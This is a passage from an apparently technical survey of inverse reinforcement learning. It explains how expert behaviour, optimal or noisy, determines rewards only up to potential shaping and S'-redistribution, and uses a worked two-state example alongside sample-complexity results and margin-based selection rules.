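The true averages correspond to V(A) = 16/9, V(B) = 2 and a penalty of 8/9 in each state. If negative penalties were allowed, any four numbers would fit the table for some choice of V and c. The observer can therefore infer from the expert's behaviour only that the two penalties are not negative, which does not determine any of the four rewards.

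The value term moves reward between time steps without changing which actions are best. It has the same form as potential shaping, which the next section covers. The penalty can differ between unused actions, and behaviour gives no evidence about its size. Metelli and colleagues also note that the feasible set depends only on which actions the expert takes, not on how often it takes them. For example, an optimal expert who takes two actions 50 per cent of the time each has the same feasible set as one who takes them 99 and 1 per cent of the time.

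The set always includes a reward that favours the expert's own actions, like the one in the previous section. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) points out that setting V to zero and each penalty to 1 gives a reward of 0 for those actions and −1 for all others. Such a reward is a copy of the policy, and it would fail in the same way if the buttons were swapped.

### What optimal behaviour determines

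Skalse and colleagues describe the same ambiguity as a set of changes to the reward, and they allow the reward to depend on the next state. They call a change from R₁ to R₂ an optimality-preserving transformation if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

Σ P(s'|s,a) [R₂(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. Ψ is the value function under R₂. The inequality then says that no action is worth more than Ψ(s), and the condition for equality makes the optimal actions the same under both rewards.

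"Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning" proves that a maximally supportive optimal policy, which takes every optimal action with positive probability, determines the reward up to transformations that preserve the set of optimal actions in each state. These include multiplying the reward by a positive number and S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps their average the same. S'-redistribution preserves the optimal actions because they depend only on that average. The complete set of optimal policies determines the reward to the same extent, so watching every optimal expert would reveal nothing more than watching one who uses all the optimal actions.

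For an observer who wants an optimal policy in the same environment, this ambiguity is harmless, since every reward in the class leads to the same optimal policies. It causes trouble when the reward has to compare policies that are not optimal. Take two rewards for the two-state example with V = 0 and different penalties, and suppose that the agent starts in A or B with equal probability. The last two columns show the expected return of an agent that always stays and of one that always moves:

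| Reward | Penalty for staying in A | Penalty for moving in B | Always stay | Always move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8/9 | 8/9 | 1 | 1 |
| First alternative | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Second alternative | 3 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

All three rewards have the same unique optimal policy, which is to move in A and stay in B. But "always stay" and "always move" are equally good under the true reward, while the first alternative ranks "always stay" higher and the second ranks "always move" higher. No amount of data from the optimal expert can show which ranking is right.

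Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so a designer may want the recovered reward to rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones. They leave the exact ambiguity of that ranking as an open problem.

The reward is more ambiguous when the observer has only trajectories, because they leave out the states that an optimal expert never visits. Skalse and colleagues prove that trajectories determine the reward up to the same kind of transformation, except that any actions may be optimal in the unvisited states. The rewards in those states can vary widely, but they must still be consistent with the expert's decision not to go there.

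For example, suppose the expert starts in B and stays there, earning 1 per step. The observer can still suppose that staying in A earns 100 per step, which gives A a value of 200. Pressing "move" in B would then lead to future rewards worth 80.2 on average, while the expert's value is only 2, so the reward for pressing "move" in B has to be below −78.2. This explanation is consistent with the trajectories, though an observer who finds such a large penalty implausible may reject it.

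### Returning the whole set

Some researchers have responded to this ambiguity by having the algorithm output the whole feasible set of rewards. Metelli and colleagues say that postponing the choice of a single reward lets them study how much data the problem needs without also studying the effects of a particular selection rule.

In practice, the learner estimates the dynamics and the expert's policy from samples, then computes the feasible set as if the estimates were correct. Metelli and colleagues measure the error as the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets. They define the distance between two rewards as the largest difference at any state, action and time step. For each reward in either set, they find the distance to the nearest reward in the other set, and the error is the largest of these distances. Both directions are necessary. If they measured only from the estimated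 set to the true set, an estimated set containing only the zero reward would have no error, because the zero reward is feasible, even though it is far from most of the true set.

The explicit formula shows why a good estimate of the dynamics leads to a small error in the recovered rewards. In the two-state example, suppose the observer thinks a move succeeds with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8. If we use this wrong probability but keep the true V and penalties, the reward for moving changes from 0.8 to about 0.806 in A and from 0.2 to about 0.194 in B. The estimated set therefore contains a reward within about 0.006 of the true one. Metelli and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, using a more careful construction that keeps all rewards between −1 and 1.

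Their main results assume a generative model, which lets the learner ask about any situation without having to travel there. As *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, the learner names a state and an action and receives a sampled next state and a sampled expert action. Metelli and colleagues require the error to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For S states, A actions, a horizon of H steps and dynamics that may differ at each step, they prove that some problems need a number of samples of at least the order of

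(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

If the dynamics are the same at every step, H² replaces H³. Sampling every combination of state, action and time step equally often matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, so more sophisticated sampling cannot do much better in the worst case.

Two hard problems explain the terms in the second bracket. In the first, every action leads to one of two states with equal probability, except for one unknown action that is slightly more likely to reach the first state. The reward has to offset this advantage, so the learner must identify the exceptional action with high confidence, which accounts for log(1/δ). In the second problem, each action leads to one of many states, and the possible versions of the problem differ slightly in all of these probabilities. The learner must estimate the whole distribution, which accounts for the extra factor of S. When the term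 with this extra factor dominates, ten times as many states require a hundred times as many samples.

The 2021 paper gave an upper bound for discounted tasks that grows only linearly with S. Metelli and colleagues explain that the paper used an easier measure of error, which uses a pair of reference rewards to compare the two sets, instead of the worst reward in either set.

Restricting the rewards can make the set harder to estimate. Metelli and colleagues give an example with state-only rewards, in which the expert chooses between two actions that each lead to either state s₊ or state s₋. The expert's action reaches s₊ with probability slightly above one half, and the other action reaches each state with probability one half. The expert is therefore optimal only if s₊ has at least as high a reward as s₋. If the learner's estimate of the first probability falls slightly below one half, the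 estimated set instead requires s₋ to have at least as high a reward as s₊. The reward of 1 for s₊ and −1 for s₋ is in the true set, but the nearest reward in the estimated set gives 0 to both, so the error is at least 1 however small the mistake in the probability. With R(s,a), a small extra reward for the expert's action would have offset the mistake.

The same problem arises if the researcher requires the reward to be the same at every time step or the expert's action to be better by a fixed margin. With the margin requirement, the estimated set can be empty. Metelli and colleagues stress that this is a weakness of estimating the whole set through the dynamics, and that it does not make state-only rewards impossible to learn. In the two-state example, the state-only set is R(B) ≥ R(A) for any positive probability that a move succeeds, so the wrong estimate of 0.75 would still have given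 the correct set.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) studies an observer who sees both an optimal expert and other agents that perform somewhat worse. A feasible reward must then meet additional conditions, but estimating the set of feasible rewards requires more data than with the optimal expert alone.

An accurate estimate of the set also doesn't guarantee that a reward picked from it is close to the true one. If two rewards are within ε of each other, an optimal policy for one has a loss under the other that is at most proportional to Hε. But a small Hausdorff distance only ensures that the estimated set contains a reward close to the true one, and the user doesn't know which reward that is. The zero reward is also in the set, and an agent trained on it might do anything. Metelli and colleagues list the connection between their guarantee and the various selection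 rules as an open question.

### Estimating the set from a fixed record

Most applications have no generative model, only previously collected data. Lazzati and colleagues study this offline setting, in which the learner has one set of trajectories from a deterministic expert and another from an agent that may have tried other actions.

The earlier definition of the feasible set requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state at every time step, even in states the expert never reaches. A relaxed definition requires only that the expert earn the highest possible expected return from where it starts. This admits more rewards, and the learner no longer has to know what the expert would have done in states it never reached.

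The learner still needs to know the dynamics, because it can't judge whether a different action would have been better without knowing where that action leads. If nobody in the record ever tried the action, even an infinite number of trajectories will not show this. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the feasible set with two sets that the learner can estimate. The smaller contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition model consistent with the record, and the larger contains those that do so under at least one such model. The true feasible set lies between the two, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter pair of bounds can be learned from such data.

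Suppose the record contains only an expert who starts in B and stays there. The true reward is in the smaller set, because the expert already earns 1 per step, the highest reward available, so no dynamics could make it worthwhile to leave. Now consider a reward of 3 per step in A, 1 for staying in B and 0 for pressing "move" in B. The expert is right to stay if that button does nothing, but is missing out on much higher rewards if it leads to A. This reward is therefore in the larger set but not in the smaller one. It is not feasible under the true dynamics, but the record is not enough to rule it out.

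Their first algorithm, IRLO, estimates both sets by substituting observed frequencies for the true probabilities. The number of expert trajectories it needs doesn't depend on the required accuracy ε, because the expert always acts the same way in the same state and one visit is enough to learn its choice there. The trajectories only have to include every state on the expert's paths at least once. A state that occurs in 1 per cent of trajectories will appear at least once in 299 trajectories with a probability of 95 per cent. IRLO has to estimate the dynamics from the other agent's trajectories, and the number it needs grows with 1/ε².

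With limited data, IRLO's smaller set may include infeasible rewards, and its larger set may miss feasible ones. A second algorithm, PIRLO, accounts for uncertainty in the estimated dynamics so that, with high probability, its smaller set lies entirely inside the true feasible set and its larger set contains all of it. A user can then be fairly confident that a reward from the smaller set makes the expert exactly optimal. However, PIRLO needs more data than IRLO.

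### Why large state spaces defeat the approach

These bounds all grow with the number of states, which may be very large or infinite in a realistic task. The usual remedy is to use features, as in the linear rewards of the previous section. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities are also linear in the d features, which are known to the learner.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that even with this structure and a deterministic expert whom the learner can question in any state, estimating the feasible set requires a number of expert samples at least proportional to the number of states. The learner needs these samples to learn the expert's policy. If it already knows the policy, the amount of exploration it needs depends on d and H but not on the number of states.

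A second obstacle is that the set contains infinitely many rewards, so no algorithm can list them. In a small problem, a program can instead store the estimated dynamics and policy and test any reward that a user proposes. *Offline Inverse RL* includes such a test, but its running time is proportional to HS²A, which makes it too slow when S is very large.

Linear rewards can also make the feasible set too small to be useful. Lazzati and colleagues show that if no plane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the actions the expert rejects, only the zero reward remains. The previous section's single feature for pressing "move" was an example. If the features are even slightly inadequate, a strict membership test may reject every informative reward.

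### From membership to compatibility

Lazzati and colleagues propose to ask how close each candidate reward comes to explaining the expert. Let J∗(R) be the highest expected return that any policy can earn under R, and let J_E(R) be the expected return of the expert's policy. The difference

J∗(R) − J_E(R)

is the expert's suboptimality under R, which is zero if and only if R is in the feasible set (in the relaxed sense of the offline version). A small difference means that the expert would be nearly optimal if R were its true reward.

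In the two-state example, any state-only reward with R(B) ≥ R(A) has a suboptimality of zero. If R(A) is higher, the suboptimality is 8/9 of R(A) − R(B), whichever state the expert starts in. A reward of 1 for A and 0.95 for B gives a suboptimality of 0.044, and a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B gives 0.89. The feasible set excludes both rewards, although the first is almost consistent with the expert's behaviour and the second clearly contradicts it.

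This turns IRL into a classification problem, in which the learner sorts candidate rewards by how compatible they are with the demonstrations. The measure also requires less information about the expert, because the learner can estimate J_E(R) by averaging the returns of the recorded trajectories under R, without knowing the expert's action in every state. To estimate J∗(R) for any candidate that a user might propose, the learner has to explore the environment before it knows which reward it will optimise. Researchers had already studied this task, called reward-free exploration, for its own sake.

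Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm for this problem, CATY-IRL, does not need to know the expert's policy in advance. In linear MDPs, the number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of states. For small problems without features, Lazzati and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of (H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)) episodes of exploration in the worst case, and that CATY-IRL matches this up to logarithmic factors. The bound for estimating the feasible set has the same form, so the advantage of compatibility is that it can exploit features when the state space is large.

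In its review of this research, *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes another alternative, learning a mapping from value and advantage functions to rewards, whose outputs are exactly the feasible set. In the two-state example, a user would supply V(A), V(B) and the two penalties and get back four rewards, as in the explicit formula.

Neither alternative removes the original ambiguity. The zero reward has a suboptimality of zero, so it counts as perfectly compatible with every expert. Suboptimality also depends on the scale of the reward. The reward of 1 for A and 0 for B has a suboptimality of 0.89, but dividing it by 1,000 reduces this to less than 0.001, even though the wrong state still has the higher reward. Lazzati and colleagues require all rewards to lie between −1 and 1, which rules out very large rewards but not very small ones. The two rewards that rank "always stay" and "always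 move" differently both have a suboptimality of zero at any scale, so compatibility cannot distinguish between them.

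## Rewards that explain an expert who acts with noise

An optimal expert's policy shows which action is best in each state, but not how much better it is than the others. The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal expert shows both, because such an expert makes large mistakes less often than small ones. An observer who knows how often the expert makes each mistake can work out how much worse that action is than the best one.

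### What action probabilities measure

Both noisy models turn values into probabilities with the softmax function. Two actions a and b in the same state have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one probability by the other. For a soft-optimal expert, taking the logarithm then gives

α log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Qsoft(s,a) − Qsoft(s,b)

The logarithm on the left is the log-odds of a against b. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the equation holds with 1/β in place of α and Q∗ in place of Qsoft.

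In the two-state example with α = 1, the expert in both A and B presses the better button with probability 0.709 and the other with probability 0.291. The log-odds are 8/9, or about 0.89, which equals the difference in value between the two buttons.

For an optimal expert, the feasible rewards contained a penalty c(s,a) for each unused action, and the observer knew only that it was not negative. A Boltzmann-rational expert also reveals the size of each penalty, which is 1/β times the log-odds of the best action against a. In the previous section, two rewards had the same optimal policy as the true reward, but each had a penalty of 1 in one state and 3 in the other, where the true reward had 8/9 in both. Under either reward, an expert with β = 1 would press the better button 73 per cent of the time in one state and 95 per cent in the other. Under the true reward, the expert presses it 71 per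 cent of the time in both states, so an observer who sees these rates can reject the other two rewards.

This only works if the expert makes enough mistakes for the observer to count. With β = 10, the expert in the example presses the wrong button about once in 7,250 attempts. A record of 1,000 presses has an 87 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, and the observer learns little more than which button is better.

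Noise also takes the expert to more states. Unlike an optimal expert, a soft-optimal expert in B presses "move" 29 per cent of the time and so leaves on about 23 per cent of its steps. More generally, Cao and colleagues point out that a soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability. If every state can be reached from every other, a long enough record contains every action in every state many times, and the observed frequencies of actions and transitions converge to the true policy and dynamics.

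### From probabilities back to rewards

The log-odds compare values, which include everything the expert expects to collect later. To isolate the reward of a single step, Cao and colleagues write the soft-optimal policy as

α log π(a|s) = Qsoft(s,a) − Vsoft(s)

Qsoft(s,a) is the reward R(s,a) plus the discounted average of Vsoft over the next states. Substituting this and solving for the reward gives

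R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + Vsoft(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Vsoft(s')

The observer knows everything on the right except Vsoft. Unfortunately, the policy contains no information about it. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v of the state can take its place:

R(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

where E[v(s')] is the average of v over the next states that action a can lead to. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and each of these rewards makes the observed policy soft-optimal.

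To check this, suppose that v is the soft value function for the reward in the formula. The soft Q-value of action a is then α log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting these Q-values into the equation for the soft value gives v(s) + α log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so v is the soft value function, and the softmax of these Q-values is the observed policy.

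In the two-state example, the formula gives four rewards:

| State | Action | Probability | Form of the reward | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | move | 0.709 | −0.34 + 0.9v(A) − 0.4v(B) | 0.8 |
| A | stay | 0.291 | −1.23 + 0.5v(A) | 0 |
| B | stay | 0.709 | −0.34 + 0.5v(B) | 1 |
| B | move | 0.291 | −1.23 + 0.9v(B) − 0.4v(A) | 0.2 |

The table for the optimal expert had the same terms in V(A) and V(B), but its penalties were unknown. Here the data determine the constants, and only v(A) and v(B) remain free. The true averages correspond to the soft values from the first section, v(A) = 2.47 and v(B) = 2.69.

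Other choices of v give very different explanations of the same behaviour. If v is zero everywhere, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. All states are then equally valuable, so the expert has no reason to look ahead. If v(A) = 2.47 and v(B) = 0.69, the reward is 0 for staying in either state, 1.6 for pressing "move" in A and −1.6 for pressing it in B. A is then the better state, and the expert leaves it only because the reward for pressing "move" there is so high.

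According to Cao and colleagues, the underlying difficulty is that a Q-value combines the immediate reward with the expert's preferences over future states. The expert may press "move" in A because it likes pressing the button or because it wants to be in B. Its action probabilities show only how much it prefers "move" overall.

The formula also requires the observer to know α. If α is known, the expert's choices determine the scale of the reward, which was ambiguous for an optimal expert. Doubling the true reward would double the log-odds, and the expert in the example would choose the better button 86 per cent of the time instead of 71. An observer who does not know α could explain the original 71 per cent equally well with a reward twice as large and an α of 2.

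### The earlier result from economics

Economists had studied this ambiguity nearly two decades earlier, for an expert whose payoffs include hidden random terms. In what Kang calls the classical identification result, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that choices determine the remaining payoffs once the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random terms and the payoffs of one reference action. The result also applies to IRL, since the economists' expert can have the same policy as a soft-optimal one.

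The formula for R(s,a) shows why one reference action is enough. Suppose the observer knows the reward for action a₀ in every state. Rearranging the formula for this action gives

v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a₀) v(s') = R(s,a₀) − α log π(a₀|s)

There is one such equation and one unknown, v(s), for each state. The equations always have exactly one solution, for the same reason that the matrix in Ng and Russell's condition has an inverse. Once the observer has solved for v, the formula gives the rewards for all other actions.

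In the example, suppose the observer knows that staying is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. The "stay" rows of the table then give v(A) = 2.47 and v(B) = 2.69, and the "move" rows give the correct rewards of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. If the observer assumes instead that staying is worth 0 in both states, the rewards for "move" come out as 1.6 in A and −1.6 in B. Both sets of rewards fit the data perfectly, so the observer cannot tell from the data that this assumption is wrong. Researchers often make such an assumption anyway to get a single answer, as the next section explains.

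Kang shows that in the economists' model, with α = 1 and random terms with mean zero, the term −α log π(a|s) is the average hidden payoff of action a on the occasions when the expert chooses it. In state A, the expert presses "stay" only when the hidden payoff is unusually favourable to it, and the hidden payoff for "stay" then averages 1.23. When the expert presses "move", the hidden payoff for "move" averages only 0.34. Adding the soft Q-values, 1.23 for "stay" and 2.12 for "move", gives a total of 2.47 in both cases, which is Vsoft(A). Rarer choices have lower soft Q-values, and their larger average hidden payoffs exactly make up the difference.

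### Potential shaping

Changing v in the formula moves reward between time steps. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the general form of this change, called potential shaping. Two rewards differ by potential shaping if there is a function Φ of the state, called the potential, such that

R₂(s,a,s') = R₁(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

for every state, action and next state. Along a trajectory, the added terms are

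γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Each positive term cancels with the negative term that follows it, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence its starting state, so it has no reason to behave differently. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

The same cancellation applies from any state onwards. Shaping therefore lowers the Q-values of all actions in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that this also holds for soft Q-values, so neither noisy expert would change its policy.

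The second section compared a reward of 1 for arriving in B with a reward of 2 for being in B. They differ by potential shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2:

| Transition | 1 for arriving in B | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | 2 for being in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B to A | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The change of −Φ(s₀) explains why the two returns differ only for an agent that starts in B.

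Adding a constant to every reward is also potential shaping. A potential that equals c in every state adds (γ − 1)c to the reward at each step, so in the example a potential of −2 everywhere adds 1. This doesn't change any policy if the process goes on forever, but many tasks have terminal states, where nothing more happens and the reward is always zero. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in those states. Without this condition, adding 1 to the reward at every step before the end would count as shaping, although it would give the agent a reason to delay finishing.

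### The full equivalence class

With rewards of the form R(s,a,s'), the observer also has to allow for S'-redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues define by the condition

Σ P(s'|s,a) R₂(s,a,s') = Σ P(s'|s,a) R₁(s,a,s')

for every state and action. This condition puts no limit on the rewards for impossible transitions.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy and a soft-optimal policy each determine R(s,a,s') up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Two rewards therefore produce the same noisy policy if and only if some combination of these two changes turns one into the other.

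The proof for the soft-optimal expert uses the fact that softmax probabilities stay the same only if every input changes by the same amount. If two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy, their soft Q-values can therefore differ only by an amount B(s) that depends only on the state. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation shows that the average reward of each action differs by B(s) − γE[B(s')]. Potential shaping with Φ = −B produces this difference. Any remaining difference between the rewards averages zero for every state and action, so it is S'-redistribution.

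The proof for the Boltzmann-rational expert uses advantages. The most likely action in each state is optimal, so its advantage is zero, and the log-odds of the other actions relative to it give their advantages. Skalse and colleagues show that the advantages determine the reward up to the same two changes.

This also gives a way to check whether two rewards belong to the same class. We can pick any policy and compute the advantage of every action under each reward. If all the advantages match, the rewards are equivalent. For the optimal policy in the example, each of the two unused actions has an advantage of −8/9 under both the reward for arriving in B and the reward for being in B.

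Potential shaping gives an equivalent reward under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor is the same. S'-redistribution preserves averages only for the dynamics that produced the data, and a later section examines what happens when the dynamics change. Cao and colleagues make the related point that, for fixed dynamics, the shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell does not describe all the rewards that fit a given policy.

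The same observed policy can also lead to different classes under the two models. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the observer has to divide π(a|s) in the formula by the highest probability in that state. In the example, this only adds 0.34 to every reward, because the highest probability is 0.709 in both states. If the expert chose the better button 71 per cent of the time in A and 90 per cent in B, it would add 0.34 in A and 0.11 in B. No combination of shaping and S'-redistribution can produce that difference here, so the observer would have to decide which model is right.

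Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer who sees trajectories instead of the whole policy faces additional ambiguity only about the rewards of transitions that the expert can never reach from its starting states. The two-state example has no such transitions, except the impossible ones that S'-redistribution already covers.

### Why the class ranks all policies correctly

Rewards that fit an optimal expert could disagree about whether "always stay" is better than "always move", but those that fit a noisy expert always rank policies the same way, provided that the agent stays in the same environment. S'-redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected return, and potential shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average of −Φ over the starting states. Neither therefore changes the order of the policies or the differences between their expected returns.

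For example, suppose the agent starts in A or B with equal probability. The table shows the expected returns of three policies under three rewards from the class:

| Reward | Always stay | Always move | Move in A, stay in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for arriving in B | 1 | 1 | 1.89 |
| 2 for being in B | 2 | 2 | 2.89 |
| Logarithm of the action's probability | −1.58 | −1.58 | −0.69 |

Even the last reward, which only restates the expert's policy, gives the right comparison between policies the expert never followed. In each row, the optimal policy has a return 0.89 higher than the other two. These returns leave out the entropy bonus, but the rewards would still agree if it were included, because the bonus depends on the policy, not the reward.

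Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The behaviour of a noisy expert with a known noise level also fixes the scale of the reward, so it determines slightly more than the ranking. Optimal behaviour determines the ranking only in an MDP with a single state and two actions.

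An expert who makes mistakes is more informative than one who makes none, because the frequency of each mistake shows how much the expert cares about avoiding it. An observer needs this information to compare policies that make different mistakes. Skalse and Abate call the remaining ambiguity unproblematic for this purpose, provided that the data come from the assumed model and the environment does not change.

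### Counting the remaining ambiguity

With n states and k actions, the policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers for each state, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Subtracting these n(k − 1) numbers from the size of the reward gives the number of free dimensions:

| Reward domain | Numbers in the reward | Free dimensions | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | n²k | nk(n − 1) + n | 8 − 2 = 6 |
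| R(s,a) | nk | n | 4 − 2 = 2 |

Cao and colleagues give this count for R(s,a), where the n free dimensions are the values of v. For R(s,a,s'), S'-redistribution adds nk(n − 1) more. Each state-action pair has n rewards, one for each next state, and only their average must stay the same, so n − 1 of them are free.

We can add the two numbers because potential shaping is also S'-redistribution only when the potential is zero. For shaping with a potential Φ to be S'-redistribution, Φ must satisfy Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s')] for every state and action. In the state where |Φ| is largest, the right-hand side is at most γ times as large as the left in absolute value, so Φ must be zero everywhere.

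In the example, S'-redistribution has four free dimensions. Two are the rewards for the impossible transitions after "stay", and the other two are the trade-offs between success and failure after "move" in A and in B. The values v(A) and v(B) add two more free dimensions. The policy determines only two numbers, the log-odds in the two states.

The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of states. With 100 states and four actions, the policy gives 300 independent numbers, while R(s,a,s') has 40,000. This leaves 39,700 free dimensions, of which 39,600 come from S'-redistribution and 100 from shaping.

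The reward is similarly ambiguous in tasks with a deadline and a separate reward for each time step. Cao and colleagues derive a version of the formula for these tasks in which v can also vary with time, but must equal a known final reward at the end. In a task with two states, two actions and three steps, the reward R(s,a) has 12 numbers. The policy determines 6 constraints on them, which leaves 6 degrees of freedom.

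### Rewards that depend only on the state

A reward of the form R(s) cannot vary between actions, so the terms in the formula that depend on the action have to cancel. Cao and colleagues turn this into a test. A state-only reward explains a soft-optimal policy if and only if some v satisfies

α log [π(a|s) / π(a₀|s)] = γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a₀)] v(s')

for every state s and action a, with a₀ as a fixed reference action. The left side is the expert's preference for a over a₀. The right side is how much better the next state is on average after a than after a₀, according to v.

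In the example, the better button is 80 percentage points more likely to lead to B in either state. With a discount factor of 0.5, the log-odds in both states must therefore equal 0.4 × (v(B) − v(A)). Since both are 8/9, the test succeeds and v(B) − v(A) = 20/9. Putting this into the rows for "stay" gives

R(B) − R(A) = 8/9 + 0.5 × 20/9 = 2

The data therefore determine the state-only reward up to an added constant. One solution is a reward of 2 for being in B and 0 for being in A, and the full set of solutions is the line R(B) = R(A) + 2, which is parallel to the diagonal. The optimal expert's behavior implied only that R(B) ≥ R(A), which holds on half of the plane.

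The test fails for an expert who chooses the better button 71 per cent of the time in A and 90 per cent in B, because v(B) − v(A) would have to equal both 2.22 and 5.49. Cao and colleagues suggest that an observer could then look for the v that comes closest to satisfying the equations. The resulting reward would still depend on the action, but as little as possible by that measure.

A state-only reward may not be unique even when it exists. If both buttons led to the same next states with the same probabilities, a soft-optimal expert would press each half the time under any R(s), so its behaviour would give no information about the reward. A later section covers the general conditions for uniqueness.

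### Does a smaller domain limit shaping?

In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that depend only on the state and action, or only on the state. They write that this restriction eliminates S'-redistribution and, in most MDPs, also rules out some potential shaping, because γΦ(s') − Φ(s) usually depends on the next state, so adding it to a reward R(s,a) may produce a function that does too. This seems to conflict with the formula of Cao and colleagues, which allows every function v for R(s,a), whatever the dynamics.

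In the example, the averaged reward for arriving in B and the reward for being in B are both functions of the state and action, and both explain the noisy expert perfectly.

However, no potential turns one directly into the other. The reward for "move" in A has to fall from 0.8 to 0 whether the move succeeds or fails, which requires Φ(A) = Φ(B). But an equal potential in both states adds the same constant to every reward, so it can't lower the reward for "move" in A by 0.8 and leave the reward for "stay" in A at 0.

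The conversion first shapes the averaged reward with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2, which gives an intermediate reward that depends on the next state. After "move" in A, this reward is −0.2 if the move succeeds and 0.8 if it fails. S'-redistribution then replaces both values with their probability-weighted average, 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The same steps give the correct rewards for the other three combinations of state and action. The starting and final rewards both have the form R(s,a), unlike the intermediate one.

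The appendix is therefore right that a smaller domain restricts potential shaping when shaping is considered alone. But restricting shaping and S'-redistribution separately underestimates the ambiguity of R(s,a) when the dynamics are random. In the example, this would leave one free dimension, the addition of a constant, when there are two. In a deterministic MDP, the state and action determine the next state, so every potential-shaped reward can be written as R(s,a), as Skalse and colleagues point out.

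Requiring the reward to depend only on the state reduces the ambiguity, because the average of Φ over the next states must then be the same for every action in a state. In the example, the two buttons lead to B with different probabilities, so Φ(A) and Φ(B) must be equal, and the reward is determined up to an added constant.

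## How algorithms choose one reward

An observer who knows the expert's whole policy still has infinitely many rewards to choose from. In the two-state example, an optimal expert's policy is consistent with every state-only reward that has R(B) ≥ R(A). If the expert is noisy, the consistent state-only rewards form a line, and the consistent rewards R(s,a) form a plane. A researcher needs a single reward to train an agent or publish an estimate, and each of the main IRL algorithms has a rule for picking one.

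### The largest margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell pick the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from the alternatives. Let m(s,a) be the entry for state s on the left-hand side of their condition, (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R. It measures how much better the next state is on average after the expert's action than after action a. Their linear program is

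maximise Σ min m(s,a) − λ Σ |R(s)|

subject to m(s,a) ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax

Both sums run over the states. The minimum runs over the actions that the expert does not take, so only the best of those actions in each state counts.

In the example, m(s,a) is 8/9 × (R(B) − R(A)) in both states, so the program maximises

16/9 × (R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)

Suppose Rmax is 1. Starting from zero, each unit added to R(B) or subtracted from R(A) adds 16/9 to the objective and incurs a penalty of λ. The program therefore returns the bounds, −1 for A and +1 for B, if λ is below 16/9, and zero for both if λ is above 16/9.

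The term with λ is an L1 penalty on the total size of the rewards. The Gradient explains that it favours rewards that are nonzero in only a few states, and that a larger λ gives a simpler reward. With two actions, and if the constraints m(s,a) ≥ 0 do not affect the solution, a state keeps a nonzero reward only if one unit of reward there changes the total margin by more than λ.

The recovered rewards for A and B differ by 2, as the true rewards do, but only by coincidence. With Rmax = 5, the program would have returned −5 and +5. An optimal expert's behaviour gives no information about the scale of the reward, so the scale comes from the researcher's choice of Rmax.

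Maximising the margin rules out the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. But it also assumes that the expert's preferences are as strong as the bounds permit. For the earlier driver with a habit, it would recover a strong preference for the first route, if any allowed reward can express one.

In 2006, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich reversed the problem with maximum margin planning, which fixes the margin and finds the smallest weights that achieve it. The program in Oh's slides minimises half the squared length of the weight vector plus a penalty for slack. Each demonstration's return plus its slack must be at least the return of every alternative plus that alternative's loss, which increases the more the alternative differs from the demonstration.

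For the two-state example, let the loss be the discounted number of steps on which a policy presses a different button from the expert. Under a state-only reward, each wrong press reduces the return by 4/9 × (R(B) − R(A)). This reduction must be at least 1, so R(B) must exceed R(A) by at least 9/4. The smallest weights with this difference are −1.125 for A and 1.125 for B, and the program returns them if the penalty on slack is large enough.

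Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this method has serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than everything else. They say this happens often, for example because the expert makes mistakes or the model leaves out something the expert can see.

### Maximum entropy

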